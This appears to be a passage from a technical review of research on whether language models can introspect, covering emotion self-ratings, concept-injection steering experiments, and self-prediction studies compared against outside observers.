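For the revision, Martorell and Bianchi used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 conversations per model. They added each question to a copy of the conversation, so it could not affect later turns. This let them compare the model's state after the question with its state at the start of the next ordinary reply, where nobody had asked for a rating.

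The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changes, on average, when the probe score differs by one standard deviation. The researchers first removed the general trend over the conversation.

| When they measured the state | Happiness | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the reply before the question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| At the start of the rating | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
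| At the next ordinary reply | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Across all models and states, the probe score before the question explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, compared with 8.4% for the score after it. Asking how the model had felt while writing its previous reply strengthened the link with the earlier state only slightly, so the phrase "right now" in the original question does not explain why that link is weak.

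The question itself changed the probe scores. On average, the happiness score after the question was 2.8 standard deviations lower than at the next ordinary reply, and the interest score was 5.3 lower. Asking the model to rate the length of the previous reply lowered both scores by almost the same amounts, so the change seems to come from the request for a rating rather than from reflection on an emotion.

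The probe score after the question is also an imperfect measure of the state. It comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. This could make the rating look more closely tied to the later state than it is, but it does not explain why the rating is so weakly linked to the earlier state.

Martorell and Bianchi then varied the timing of steering in Llama-3.2-3B. Steering only the conversation before the question barely changed ratings of happiness, interest and impulsivity, even though it moved the probe score during the last reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations. For ratings of focus, it produced 29% of the effect of steering throughout. Steering only from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of that effect across the four states.

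Most of the effect therefore required steering during the question or answer, when the vector could also push the model towards a higher or lower digit. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an injection that ended before the question still raised the probability of "yes" substantially. The Llama model is much smaller and was steered at only five layers, compared with 22 in Qwen, so the steering may have left a weaker trace for later attention to use.

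The earlier version took the effect of steering as evidence that the ratings depended on the internal state. The revision still finds a causal effect, but mainly from the state during the question and answer. It concludes that researchers should not use a rating to measure the state before the question unless they have shown that the rating tracks that state.

Removing the trend over the conversation does not by itself explain why the results changed. Without that adjustment, 7 of the 32 combinations of model and state had a significant positive association with the earlier state, and 11 had a significant negative one. The revision also used new probes and more conversations, so comparing the two versions does not show which change mattered most.

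## Does the model recognise its own state or only that something is unusual?

Even when neither yes-bias nor the vector's direct effect on the answer explains a correct report, the model may have detected only that something changed, without identifying the concept the researcher injected. It may also say the same about any model the researcher mentions, in which case the report would not show that it recognised a change in its own processing. If it gives the same report after reading a strange prompt, it may not distinguish altered activations from unusual input.

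### Wrong guesses about the concept

If a model has partial access to an injected concept, its wrong guesses should often be close to that concept, such as "cake" after an injection of "bread". Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report a very different pattern in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, a version of their study of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Across 821 concepts, Qwen claimed detection and named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

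Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts (4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale of human ratings) and more pleasant. Llama's wrong guesses were also more concrete and pleasant, and they were more common words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that both models default to ordinary, pleasant words when they can't identify the injected concept.

The table gives the probability that each model's answer starts with "apple" when the model is asked for words without any injection. This control tests whether "apple" is simply a default word.

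| Prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Name a word. | 96.9% | 0.01% |
| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% | under 0.01% |
| Pick a random word. | 2.4% | under 0.01% |
| What word are you thinking of? | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Qwen defaults to "apple" under some wordings, but hardly ever under the last prompt, which is the closest to the injection question. Llama has no such default, so its preference for "apple" under injection remains unexplained. A closer comparison would start the model's reply with "Yes, the thought is about" and let the model finish it without an injection. If "apple" were as common in these replies as in the wrong guesses, the injection would have contributed nothing to the choice of word.

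The absence of near misses is weaker evidence than it seems, because the grading removed them from the 4,733 wrong guesses regardless of what the model knew. The researchers told the grading model, Claude 3 Haiku, to be very lenient and to accept anything in the same "semantic neighborhood" as the injected concept. "Weather" counted as correct for lightning, and only clearly unrelated words counted as wrong. A fairer test would take every guess, right or wrong, and compare its similarity to the injected concept with its similarity to the other 820 concepts.

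Lenient grading can only raise the success rate, which was still low. At layer 65, Qwen named the injected concept or a related one in 10.5% of its coherent responses.

### When the right word appears

Lederman and Mahowald also measured how many words into the response the model made its guess. They used injections at layers 20 to 35 of Qwen, where detection was strong, and repeated each combination of concept, layer and strength four times. "Apple" and other wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response. Correct guesses came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35.

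They infer that the model does not choose a concept when it detects the injection. It starts towards a default such as "apple", and the right word appears only if continued steering pushes the text away from it. This fits the finding that stopping the vector before the reply reduced correct naming at later layers but hardly affected detection. By the 43rd word, the model has also written several phrases under steering and could infer the concept from them. Lindsey's internality criterion excludes answers inferred in this way.

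The delay could also occur because a model with a weak sense of the concept describes it before naming it, which takes more words. However, only nine of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength produced the right concept in every repetition, which counts against reliable access. Partial access could still produce an occasional correct guess.

### Putting the answer in the prompt

In their priming experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the "Ok." in the model's first turn with the injected concept, so when that concept was "blood", the model appears to have answered the researcher's introduction with "Blood."

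Priming improved detection in both models, but it improved naming more. The largest gains in correct naming were at layer 65 in Qwen, from 10.5% to 30.9%, and at layer 50 in Llama, from 4.5% to 17.1%. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models detect a change internally and work out the concept by other means.

The gain in naming is unsurprising because the answer is now in the text, where any reader could find it. It shows that the model can use such a clue, but not where its guesses come from without one. Priming with a different word would be more informative. If the vector is for bread and the model's turn says "Blood.", an answer of "blood" would come from the text and "bread" from the vector.

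The primed trials without an injection are more revealing. Neither model ever claimed that somebody had injected a thought into it, although it had apparently just said "Blood." for no reason. If the models reported an injection whenever anything in the conversation was odd, they should have done so here. They could recognise the oddity when they saw the same exchange as a transcript of another model. Qwen judged in 58% of these trials that the other model had received an injection, and Llama did so in 29%. The models seem to require more evidence before saying this of themselves, perhaps because they were trained to deny having thoughts.

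### Asking about the wrong concept

Yes/no answers can also test for content if the question names a concept. In a mismatch test, the experimenter asks whether the model detects an injected thought about bread, say, and injects either bread or something unrelated. The measure is

mismatch gap = Δ(named concept injected) − Δ(different concept injected)

where Δ is again the injection's effect on the yes/no logit difference. A model that knows the concept should have a positive gap. A general alarm or a yes-bias would produce a gap of zero.

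This test also covered the 14 open models whose answers had drifted towards an even split between "yes" and "no". It used the same concepts, layers and strengths as before, and paired each named concept with the five whose vectors differed most from its own in direction. No model had a statistically significant gap, and the estimated gaps were small.

Two explanations predict that steering will shift a model further towards "yes" when the question names the steered concept. One is that the model says "yes" because that leads to mentioning the concept, which it does most directly when the question names it. The other is that a match between the vector and a word in the prompt favours "yes". The test found no such difference, which is evidence against both. But it cannot show whether the model detects something unusual without identifying it or only has an answer bias, because both predict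 the same shift whether or not the question names the concept.

Averaging may also have hidden a real effect. A gap of 1 logit at just one of the seven layers would shrink to 0.14 in the average. The result is also limited to yes/no questions. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose from a list of nine concepts, its choice carried information about which one they had injected.

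### The part that all the vectors share

Tests of content assume that the vectors for two concepts differ mainly in the concept. How far this holds depends on the baseline words that the experimenter subtracts. Let m(X) be the average activation over a baseline list X, and m(Y) the average over another list Y. The two vectors for the concept "dust" are then

v_X(dust) = h(dust) − m(X)

v_Y(dust) = h(dust) − m(Y)

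and they differ by m(X) − m(Y). Since "dust" has dropped out, changing the list adds the same vector to every concept in the experiment. If that shared part triggers a report or favours a particular guess, the model will respond alike to all the concepts, which is exactly what detection without content looks like.

Longer lists reduce the problem. Suppose an experimenter draws two separate lists of n words at random from one pool, and the activations for different words vary independently around a common average. The cosine similarity between the two versions of a concept vector, which is 1 when they point the same way, is then about n/(n + 1). This is 0.5 for lists of one word, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for 100, the number Lindsey used. Longer lists don't help if the two lists contain different sorts of words, such as tools and emotions, because their averages will still differ.

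Repeating an experiment with a very different baseline list would show whether the part that the injected vectors share matters. A researcher who tried this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 could not get past the first step, because the model did not detect injections at all. Singh and colleagues avoided most of the problem by subtracting the average over the same 32 concepts they injected, so before any rescaling their vectors add up to zero and have no common part.

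### Itself or another model

A steered model could infer an injection without access to its own state. Steering towards blood raises the probability the model assigns to text about blood, so an ordinary prompt and a reply of "Ok." become less probable than usual. The model might treat this mismatch as a sign of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald call this probability matching and compare it to concluding that you are drunk because the room is spinning, whereas direct access would be more like feeling drunk.

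Their third-person control tests for this inference. The model reads a transcript in which a researcher tells "another AI model" about the injections, the other model says "Ok.", and the researcher asks it whether it detects one. The transcript ends there, and the model must say whether it believes somebody injected a thought into the other model. The other model is fictional, and the vector goes into the model reading the transcript. If that model judges only by how improbable the text is, it should report an injection as often as when it is asked about itself.

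Neither question produced false positives without steering. With steering, the models also reported injections in the other model, so the inference may account for some of the apparent detection. But when the injections were at early layers, the models reported them in themselves more often than in the other model. In Qwen, the gap reached 51 percentage points at layer 25 and strength 6, and 46 points at layer 30 and strength 5. Llama's largest gap was about 15 points, at layer 40. When the injections were at layers 65 to 75, Qwen's reports about the other model rose steeply, and at the highest strengths they were more frequent than its reports about itself.

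Each model named the injected concept correctly most often at the layer where it also most often claimed an injection in the other model (layer 70 in Qwen and layer 30 in Llama), not where the first-person advantage was largest. The model may identify the concept from what it expects the text to be about, or both rates may rise wherever steering affects the output most.

Lederman and Mahowald considered whether the gap could be explained by a modesty bias, which would make models more willing to attribute strange mental states to themselves than to others. In the primed trials without an injection, models were more willing to attribute these states to others. The primed trials were also evidence against a simple yes-bias, because steering reduced Qwen's reports about the other model from 58% to as low as 34%. Steering a model towards blood presumably makes it assign a higher probability to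 "Blood." as a reply.

The researchers first took the gap at early layers as evidence of direct access, but lost confidence in that reading after further experiments with Qwen, described in an appendix. The third-person prompt is much longer than the standard one, so they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, using the same transcript but replacing "another AI model" with "yourself". With these prompts, reports at early layers were about as rare as in the third-person condition. In one version, they asked the model to answer "based on your current internals". This made little difference, so the drop did not come from asking about the past.

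They then wrote a short third-person prompt that addresses the model as "you, Qwen" and asks about injections into "Chat", a second participant with its own role in the conversation. Qwen reported injections into Chat far more often than it had for the other model in the long prompt, though in many cases still significantly less than for itself. The table summarises the results for injections at early layers.

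| | Question about itself | Question about another model |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | Frequent reports | Fewer reports, but far more than with the long prompt |
| Long prompt with a transcript | Few reports | Few reports |

The original comparison was between the top left and bottom right cells, which differ both in whose state the question is about and in the form of the prompt. The form turned out to matter a great deal, so a control meant to remove one alternative explanation had introduced another. Only comparisons within a row isolate the effect of asking about another model, and the researchers could make them only after filling in the two missing cells.

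They attribute the drop to the length of the prompt, but the long prompts also quote the conversation instead of having the model take part in it. Adding neutral text to the standard trial would test the effect of length alone. Longer prompts do not always reduce detection, since a long explanatory document greatly increased it in the smaller Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested.

The remaining gap in the top row supports direct access, as Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge. They are cautious because the result depends heavily on wording and the prompt uses a role that was absent from Qwen's training. Qwen is also a chat model, so it might interpret "Chat" as referring to itself, which would make the gap too small. Lederman and Mahowald ran this test at only one injection strength.

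Reports about another model are not always a sign of bias, either. If steering gives Qwen some evidence that something is wrong, and the only question is about Chat, Qwen may attribute the disturbance to Chat. It would then have information about its own state without recognising that the state was its own.

### An injection or a strange prompt

Singh and colleagues added what they call a gaslight condition to the standard trial. They add text to the prompt telling the model to fixate on a concept, such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything is about sushi", but do not alter its activations. A model that can tell an internal change from a textual one should not mistake this for an injection.

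The researchers tested Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B in two settings. In the two-way setting, the model could answer only that the researcher had or had not injected a thought. In the three-way setting, it could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt, and the instructions said that each possibility made up a third of the trials. The researchers randomised the order of the options. They searched for the layers and strengths at which each model was most often correct, then ran 250 injection trials per concept.

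In the two-way setting, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma behaved much like Lindsey's Claude models, with few false positives and a fair detection rate. But they also reported an injected thought when the prompt had only told them to be obsessed with something. Qwen almost never reported anything.

When given three options, no model distinguished the two interventions. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "thought injection" too often. With a second wording of the prompt, it attributed real injections to the text about as often as to an injection. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen reported an intervention in at most 7.7% of the trials that had one. Llama-3.1-8B, which had shown some detection ability with two options, guessed at random on both interventions.

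Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test may reflect a general sensitivity to irregular inputs. The two-way result only weakly supports this, because neither available answer fits a gaslight trial. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi could reasonably call that an injected thought, in the everyday sense. The prompt also makes sushi more salient, as a steering vector would, so the model may be responding to a prominent concept rather than an irregularity. Trials using strange text with no dominant subject, such as scrambled sentences, could distinguish these possibilities.

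The three-way setting is a better test because it includes a correct answer for every trial. The table shows the scores that three ideal observers would get if they guessed evenly whenever they could not tell two options apart.

| Observer | No intervention | Manipulated prompt | Injection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text but detects nothing internal | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Detects that something is unusual but not its source | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
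| Has the same general alarm and also reads the text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chance is 33%, but an overall score of 67% would not show that a model can identify the source. Even a perfect score would not require a specific ability to sense injections. If the model detects something unusual and the text is ordinary, it can infer by elimination that the cause is an injection.

The models fell short of these simple observers as well. Recognising a gaslight trial takes no self-knowledge, because the instructions to obsess over sushi are in the prompt. A model that cannot label these trials as prompt manipulation either misunderstands the text or favours one answer regardless of the trial. Singh and colleagues note that some models may merely prefer one answer. Gemma's preference for "nothing happened" is a clear case, since it showed detection with two options but not when a third was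 added. The three-way results therefore do not support the claim that models have access to the source of a change, and they are also poor evidence that models can reliably detect an anomaly.

Llama-3.1-70B did best in both settings with injections at layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early passes through nearly the whole model, much as a change to the input would, so the two should be hard to tell apart. The search included later layers, but none gave better results. Singh and colleagues also concede in a footnote that some prompt could probably produce nearly the same hidden states as any given injection. If so, no model could distinguish the injection from that prompt using only its later states.

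Tasks that ask where the injection was offer some evidence that models recognise more than that something is unusual. Rubin and colleagues point out that choosing among several positions makes it harder for the model to rely on general differences between perturbed and normal inputs, although it could still succeed by checking each position separately for anything unusual. But in Zou and colleagues' task, models that located injected vectors seldom picked out a word that did not belong in the list. Together with the models' denials after "Blood.", this suggests that odd text alone does not lead models to report an injection, though both oddities were mild compared with a page of instructions to obsess over sushi.

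### Whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection

Even perfect scores in the three-way test would not show the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require, in which one process monitors another in the same system. They take this standard from research on people, where several findings distinguish monitoring from the performance being monitored. Two people can be equally accurate at a task but differ in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. Disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex can impair confidence judgements without impairing performance. Monitoring also has its own failures, such as anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their disability. For a language model, comparable evidence would be an intervention that disrupts reports about a state without disrupting the state's other effects.

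Macar and colleagues supplied part of this evidence by showing that detection fell when they reset the gates in Gemma3-27B. To meet the standard, they would also have to show that the injected concept influenced the rest of the model's text as before, and that the gates do more than promote "no" in general. Singh and colleagues call the work an important first step but say it does not settle whether the signal is first-order or second-order.

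In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues call what they found "genuine anomaly detection". They argue that the model's reports depend on its internal states "in a nontrivial way", but say they cannot clearly separate genuine from simulated introspection. The reply to Singh and colleagues builds on this finding. A system that detects a disturbance in its own processing, and reports it because of that disturbance, knows something about itself even if it knows nothing else about the disturbance. People can likewise tell that they feel unwell without knowing what is wrong.

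How much the reply achieves depends on the definition of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Detecting an injection easily meets this requirement if the third party sees only the text. It may not if the third party can read the activations, because a short program that measures their length might do as well. In their experiments, models reasoned about their temperature setting, which controls how random their word choices are. The models appeared to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one.

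The philosophical paper *Missing the Subject* criticises a looser account, on which a system introspects whenever it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. The paper argues that this account misses what makes introspection a distinct ability, so a model that meets it may still tell us little about its other capacities or about consciousness. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of "introspective blindsight", in which someone reliably guesses the answers to questions about their own mind without any accompanying inner experience. It is unclear whether that person introspects. The essay adds that people may unconsciously track their own beliefs to follow a conversation, which is an even weaker candidate for introspection.

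The reply is reasonable as a claim about a limited ability, but it assumes that the model treats the anomaly as its own. Suppose the same signal leads a model to report an injection in whichever model the question names. The signal then carries information about the model's state, but the model isn't using it as information about itself. The best evidence that Qwen does use the signal as information about itself is the gap that remained with the short prompts. A replication with familiar roles, more injection strengths and more than one model would test the reply better than further argument over the word "introspection".

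## Could an observer predict the model as well as it predicts itself?

In self-prediction studies, researchers usually change nothing inside the model, so no added vector can push it towards "yes" or a particular concept. They ask the model how it would respond to a prompt, run that prompt in a separate conversation, and compare the prediction with the response.

A correct forecast doesn't always require self-knowledge. Anyone could predict that a model will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Researchers therefore compare the model's forecasts of its own answers with those of an outside observer. If the model's forecasts are more accurate, what that shows depends on the observer.

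| Observer | Explanation that a win rules out |
|---|---|
| A rule that always gives the model's most common answer | The model knows only its overall habits |
| A simple classifier that sees only the input | Cues in the text give the answer away |
| The same model, asked about AI systems in general | The model knows only how such systems tend to behave |
| Another model trained on the first one's behaviour | The record of past behaviour gives the answer away |
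| A near-copy of the model | Any sufficiently similar model would do as well |

Even the simplest observer can be hard to beat. If editing a prompt changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, an observer that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) therefore gives credit only for improvement over such a rule.

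No model could predict itself better than every observer could. Without an injection, a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text, so an observer with a copy of the model could run it on the same text and read any of its activations. In these studies, privileged access means an advantage over an observer with less information or less computing power.

### Predicting the second character of an answer

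Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for later studies in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt that began "Suppose you were asked the following" and asked about a property of the response it would give, such as its second character or whether a numerical answer would be even. The model therefore could not succeed just by answering the prompt. It had to reply without writing out its reasoning.

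Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets it had not trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

For the observer, they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

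| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Testing in both directions matters because one model may be a better predictor, or its behaviour easier to predict. Suppose that accuracy is the sum of the predictor's skill, the target's predictability, and a bonus d when the two are the same model. Skill and predictability then cancel in

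2d = (48.5 + 49.4) − (31.8 + 36.6) = 29.5

which makes the advantage of predicting oneself about 15 percentage points. Lack of training data does not explain it. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

The researchers also tested whether the model's forecasts would change when its behaviour changed. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also changed its answers to other prompts, but included no questions about its own behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorised description of its old habits, its forecasts would have matched the old behaviour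 more often than the new.

Models did not have an advantage in predicting themselves on every task. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour was 76.5% accurate. Models also failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

### Simulating the answer

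Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the models fail on long responses, which they cannot work out in a single pass. It would also explain why their predictions followed the changed behaviour, since the retrained weights would produce the new answer in both tasks.

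The objection is that self-simulation requires very little self-knowledge. To predict whether its answer to 17 × 23 will be odd, a calculator would only have to multiply the numbers and check the last digit. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but not that it involves the second-order computation they also require. Lindsey likewise thinks models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, and that this does not show explicit awareness of their own processing.

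Self-simulation could still count as self-knowledge under the looser definition used for injection experiments, because later layers detect and report an answer that earlier layers have computed. But it reveals only what the model would say, which a researcher could learn by running the prompt, and not why the model would say it.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

A model might also predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* with 21 open models, including versions of the OLMo models that differed only in their random training seed.

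They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model gave the two sentences. The prompted measure came from questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with the answer options in both orders. For every pair of models, they correlated model A's prompted preferences with model B's direct ones. If A has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-copy's probabilities.

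On 294 sentence pairs about which the models disagreed, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a version with another seed. More similar models generally predicted each other better, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. The same was true when models chose the next word of a text, including when the text was a random sequence of words and there was no right answer for the models to agree on.

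These results weaken the case for privileged access in Binder and colleagues' study, which did not control for similarity between models. They don't refute it, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly without it. The correlations never exceeded 0.25 even within a model, so the prompted answers carried little information about the probabilities. The versions with different seeds also had only 7 or 13 billion parameters. A more decisive experiment would fine-tune two versions with different seeds, as Binder and colleagues did with their models, and have them predict each other.

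*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features represent and how changes to their activations or inputs would affect them. Models explained themselves better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. But models also explained another model's features better when the two were more similar, so similarity may account for some of the advantage.

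### Temperature and the thermometer

Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a "lightweight" definition of introspection, which requires only an accurate report with a causal link to the state it describes. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues propose a stricter alternative, which compares the model with observers that use no more computation than it does.

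In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so this counts as introspection under the lightweight definition, although anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures, and no better than chance.

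The result shows how a model can appear to report a setting when it is really judging the style of its text. It is weaker evidence about access to activations, because temperature takes effect only after the network computes its logits, so the model can detect the setting only through the sampled words.

### Decision weights that nobody could guess

Another way to rule out general knowledge is to give the model a random property. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

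score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the normalised value of an attribute. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense could not reveal his weights.

The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. After training, the researchers estimated the weights the models were actually using from 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, so the models could not infer the weights from choices they had just made.

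| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models learned from the correct weights of half the characters and then reported the weights of the other half, so they could not have memorised the answers from these examples.

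The low correlations in the first row rule out common sense as an explanation for the other two, but not learning from the 5,000 choices, which contain enough information to estimate the weights. An observer with the same examples might have done as well. The obvious observer would be another model trained on the choices, but it would probably adopt Macbeth's preferences itself, so researchers would have to present the choices as somebody else's. Plunkett and colleagues did not run such a test. They acknowledge that the training may have taught the models to report the weights as well as use them, without any introspection.

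Training on accurate reports also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. However, these preference weights were not random. If a model associates Jean Valjean with a preference for cheap cereal, that association could guide both its choice and its report, and another model might well have the same association.

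### Classifiers that see only the input

In some studies, models predict labels that come from their own activations. In a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models read sentences about everyday actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers trained a probe on each model's activations to distinguish ethical from unethical actions, then gave each sentence one of two labels based on its position along the probe's direction. They gave each model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The models did well, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their activations.

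But the labels largely reflect whether an action is ethical, and the model can judge that from the sentence. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly shuffling the ethical and unethical labels before training the probe. This gave a new direction in the activations that didn't match any obvious property of the sentences. A model with access to its activations could in principle still learn this direction from examples, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

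Random relabelling changes the state that the model has to report and removes the cues in the text. Label aliasing changes only the word for the state, so it should not affect a model that understands the aliases, whether the model relies on its activations or on those cues.

Models may still have some access to their activations despite the collapse. They may be able to read only directions that mean something to them, just as a person can report feeling sad but not the average activity of an arbitrary set of neurons.

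Singh and colleagues also trained input-only classifiers, which received only the average of the model's initial vectors for the words, before any layer had processed them. For this test, the experimenters had labelled each sentence by its position along the direction in which the model's activations varied most, so the labels had no predefined meaning. Given the same number of examples as the model, the classifiers matched or beat its accuracy.

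They found the same in a second experiment, where models predicted how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted. For example, the prompt might give evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The experimenters computed the strengths of the correct belief and the competing belief from the model's activations, and sorted each strength into one of three groups. The classifiers received only the initial vectors for two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome".

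| Accuracy | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model, strength of the correct belief | 46% | 48% |
| Classifier, strength of the correct belief | 49% | 55% |
| Model, strength of the rival belief | 54% | 42% |
| Classifier, strength of the rival belief | 57% | 48% |

The classifiers may have had an advantage, because Singh and colleagues drew their training examples from a pool of 450, while the models learned from only 30 examples in the prompt. Even so, the names alone carry enough information to explain the models' scores. The classifier results cannot show whether the models used that information, only that they needed no other information to get those scores.

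*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) used a task that an outside reader could not solve from the text. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The score came from a probe that measured, for example, how positive the model's activations were, but the model was not told this. In other conversations, the researchers reversed the score or made it random.

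The activations became more positive under all three kinds of score, so most of the change was unrelated to the feedback. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across the four models and three datasets. This task tests control, which may be harder than reporting, so a model could fail to change a state it can detect.

### Wrong examples in the prompt

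A forecast can also depend too heavily on examples in the prompt. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, tested this by asking unsteered models how they would answer under steering. The experiment had three steps:

1. Steer the model towards one emotion, such as joy, and record its answer to a question. Do the same for a second emotion, such as anger.
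2. Remove the steering and ask the model what it would answer if steered towards joy.
3. Repeat the second step with example answers in the prompt that really came from steering towards anger.

The researchers scored each forecast by how many content words it shared with the two steered answers. Let S be this overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

source pull = S(forecast, anger answer) − S(forecast, joy answer)

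so a positive value means that the forecast was closer to the wrong emotion.

| Source pull | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Wrong examples | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| The joy-steered answer itself | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The wrong examples pulled all three models towards the wrong answer. In another version, the prompt had the model first state either the correct emotion for the examples or a false one. The pull was close to zero in all three models after a correct statement. A false statement produced a clear pull in Gemma and Llama (+0.094 and +0.041) but not in Qwen.

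The last row of the table gives the score for a perfect forecast. Without examples, the forecasts moved only 1% to 3% of the way from zero to that score. The models could barely predict their steered answers to begin with, so there was little accuracy for the wrong examples to disrupt. Following the examples was also reasonable, since an outside observer with the same prompt would probably have followed them, though the experiment did not include such an observer.

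The unsteered model also could not have read the steered state, which existed only in another run, so the test concerns predictions about a hypothetical state rather than reports of a present one. The test is also lenient, because a forecast that resembles neither answer has a pull of zero and passes. But the same control would suit injection experiments. Researchers could put wrong examples in the prompt while the vector is active and check whether the model's report matches the vector or the examples.

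### Forecasts by newer models

Newer models may be able to predict themselves without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash on four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of their own response
- predicting what they would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning
- recognising which version of a question had produced a given response
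- guessing a secret word from clues that they had written themselves

On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The study did not control for similarity between models, so this advantage could have the same cause as the one that disappeared in Song, Mahowald and Hu's study. Every model also scored above 90% on the clue task, which left little room for differences.

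GPT 5.2 gave a more striking result on the dilemmas. Naphade and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the two choices after written reasoning (p), in a forecast of that outcome (p′) and in a quick answer (p*). They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log( pᵢ / qᵢ )

which is zero when they are identical. The forecast was much closer than the quick answer to what the model decided after reasoning. They conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But another model might have made an equally good forecast, and simply asking GPT 5.2 to imagine careful reasoning may have improved its answer. Asking it how a careful AI system would decide would test the second possibility.

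A different approach is to test whether a model's explanations help others predict it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictors were more accurate for all five model families when given a model's own explanation of an answer than when given another model's explanation of the same answer. The replacement explanations always came from a different family, so similarity could again account for some of the benefit.

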